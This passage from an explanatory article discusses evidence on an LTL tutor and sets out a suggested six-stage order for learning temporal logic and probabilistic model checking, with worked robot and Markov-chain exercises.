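By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 of them (23.4 percent) wrong. Implicit G was the most common cause, behind 28.7 percent of the wrong answers. The overall error rate isn't comparable with those in the surveys, because the tutor's users choose from given answers and the tutor concentrates on their weak points. The ranking of misconceptions may also depend on which wrong answers the tutor offers most often.

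These users had little practice, answering about nine questions each on average. They made 530 mistakes in total, so at most 106 of them, fewer than half, can have made the five needed to see the explanations of misconceptions.

The paper doesn't measure whether the tutor improves learning. *Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad and colleagues, addresses this with a regression that relates the probability of a correct answer to the number of questions a student has answered, allowing for differences between students and in the difficulty of the formulas. The regression can't show that the tutor caused any improvement, because students may be attending lectures at the same time. A better test would randomly assign some students to the tutor and others to ordinary exercises, then have both groups write formulas for new requirements several weeks later.

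Other teaching tools have the same gap. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches people to read simple temporal formulas, but leaves the game's effect on learning to future research. The program of TEAL (2026), a workshop on tools for teaching logic, also listed a paper on an LTL tutor, so more evidence may follow.

### A suggested order of study

The following order is a recommendation that nobody has tested as a curriculum. It starts with traces because people in the surveys judged single traces more accurately than they wrote formulas. Someone who will only write rules for logs or tool calls can do the first two stages with finite traces and skip the rest.

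1. **Label traces.** Take four formulas, such as G(*request* → F *delivered*), GF *charging*, FG *charging* and ¬*going* U *permission*, and decide whether each is true of a series of traces. Include late requests and loops through two states. The learner has mastered this after 20 correct answers in a row, with a reason for each. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting any given set of 20 right.

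2. **Write LTL formulas.** Formalize "The robot sounds its horn in the step before it sets off", where *going* stays true throughout a crossing and the robot starts at rest. One answer is ¬*going* ∧ G((¬*going* ∧ X *going*) → *horn*). G(*horn* → X *going*) is wrong because it allows the robot to set off silently. Before writing each formula, note one trace that it should accept and one that it should reject. The learner is ready to move on when Spot finds nine out of ten new formulas equivalent to somebody else's correct answers.

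3. **Separate LTL from CTL.** Find a model in which F(*parked* ∧ X *parked*) is true but AF(*parked* ∧ AX *parked*) is false. In one solution, the robot starts parked. It can stay parked for one more step and then drive forever, or drive for one step and then park forever. Every run has two parked steps in a row, but on the run that ends in driving, the robot is never in a parked state from which every next state is also parked. The criterion is to predict both verdicts for five unfamiliar models before running nuXmv.

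4. **Test a specification on faulty models.** Model the corridor without probabilities in nuXmv or SPIN, and specify that the robot never moves through an occupied corridor and that it serves every request if the corridor keeps becoming clear. Ask a partner to make five altered versions, some with dangerous faults and some with harmless changes, such as a slower robot. The specification should reject only the faulty versions, and the learner should be able to explain every counterexample.

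5. **Check a Markov chain.** Katoen's lecture uses a die simulated with coin tosses. The first toss chooses between the numbers 1–3 and 4–6. Two more tosses pick one of the three numbers or, with probability ¼, require those two tosses again. Each number has a probability of 1/6. The learner should calculate by hand that the probability of rolling a 1 within five tosses is 5/32, and confirm it in PRISM. They should also be able to explain why a checker that approximates the answer from below may reject P≥1/6 [F *one*], although the formula is true.

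6. **Check an MDP under all schedulers.** A robot can wait, take a corridor (deliver with probability 0.99, collide with probability 0.01) or take an elevator (deliver with probability 0.95, get stuck with probability 0.05). Before running PRISM or Storm, predict Pmin and Pmax for delivery (0 and 0.99) and for collision (0 and 0.01). Then remove waiting. Pmin for delivery rises to 0.95, so P≥0.9 [F *delivered*] changes from false to true. Finally, decide whether one scheduler can deliver with probability at least 0.98 and collide with probability at most 0.005. It can't, because the best it can do within that collision limit is 0.97, by choosing between the corridor and the elevator with a coin toss. The criterion is to predict all these values for a model that somebody else has altered, and to name a scheduler that achieves each one.

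Users who go on to large models will also need to choose an algorithm. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026) compares the available methods on three sets of benchmarks, using both floating-point and exact arithmetic. It recommends value iteration, including the optimistic version, as a sensible default, but finds other methods better in some settings.
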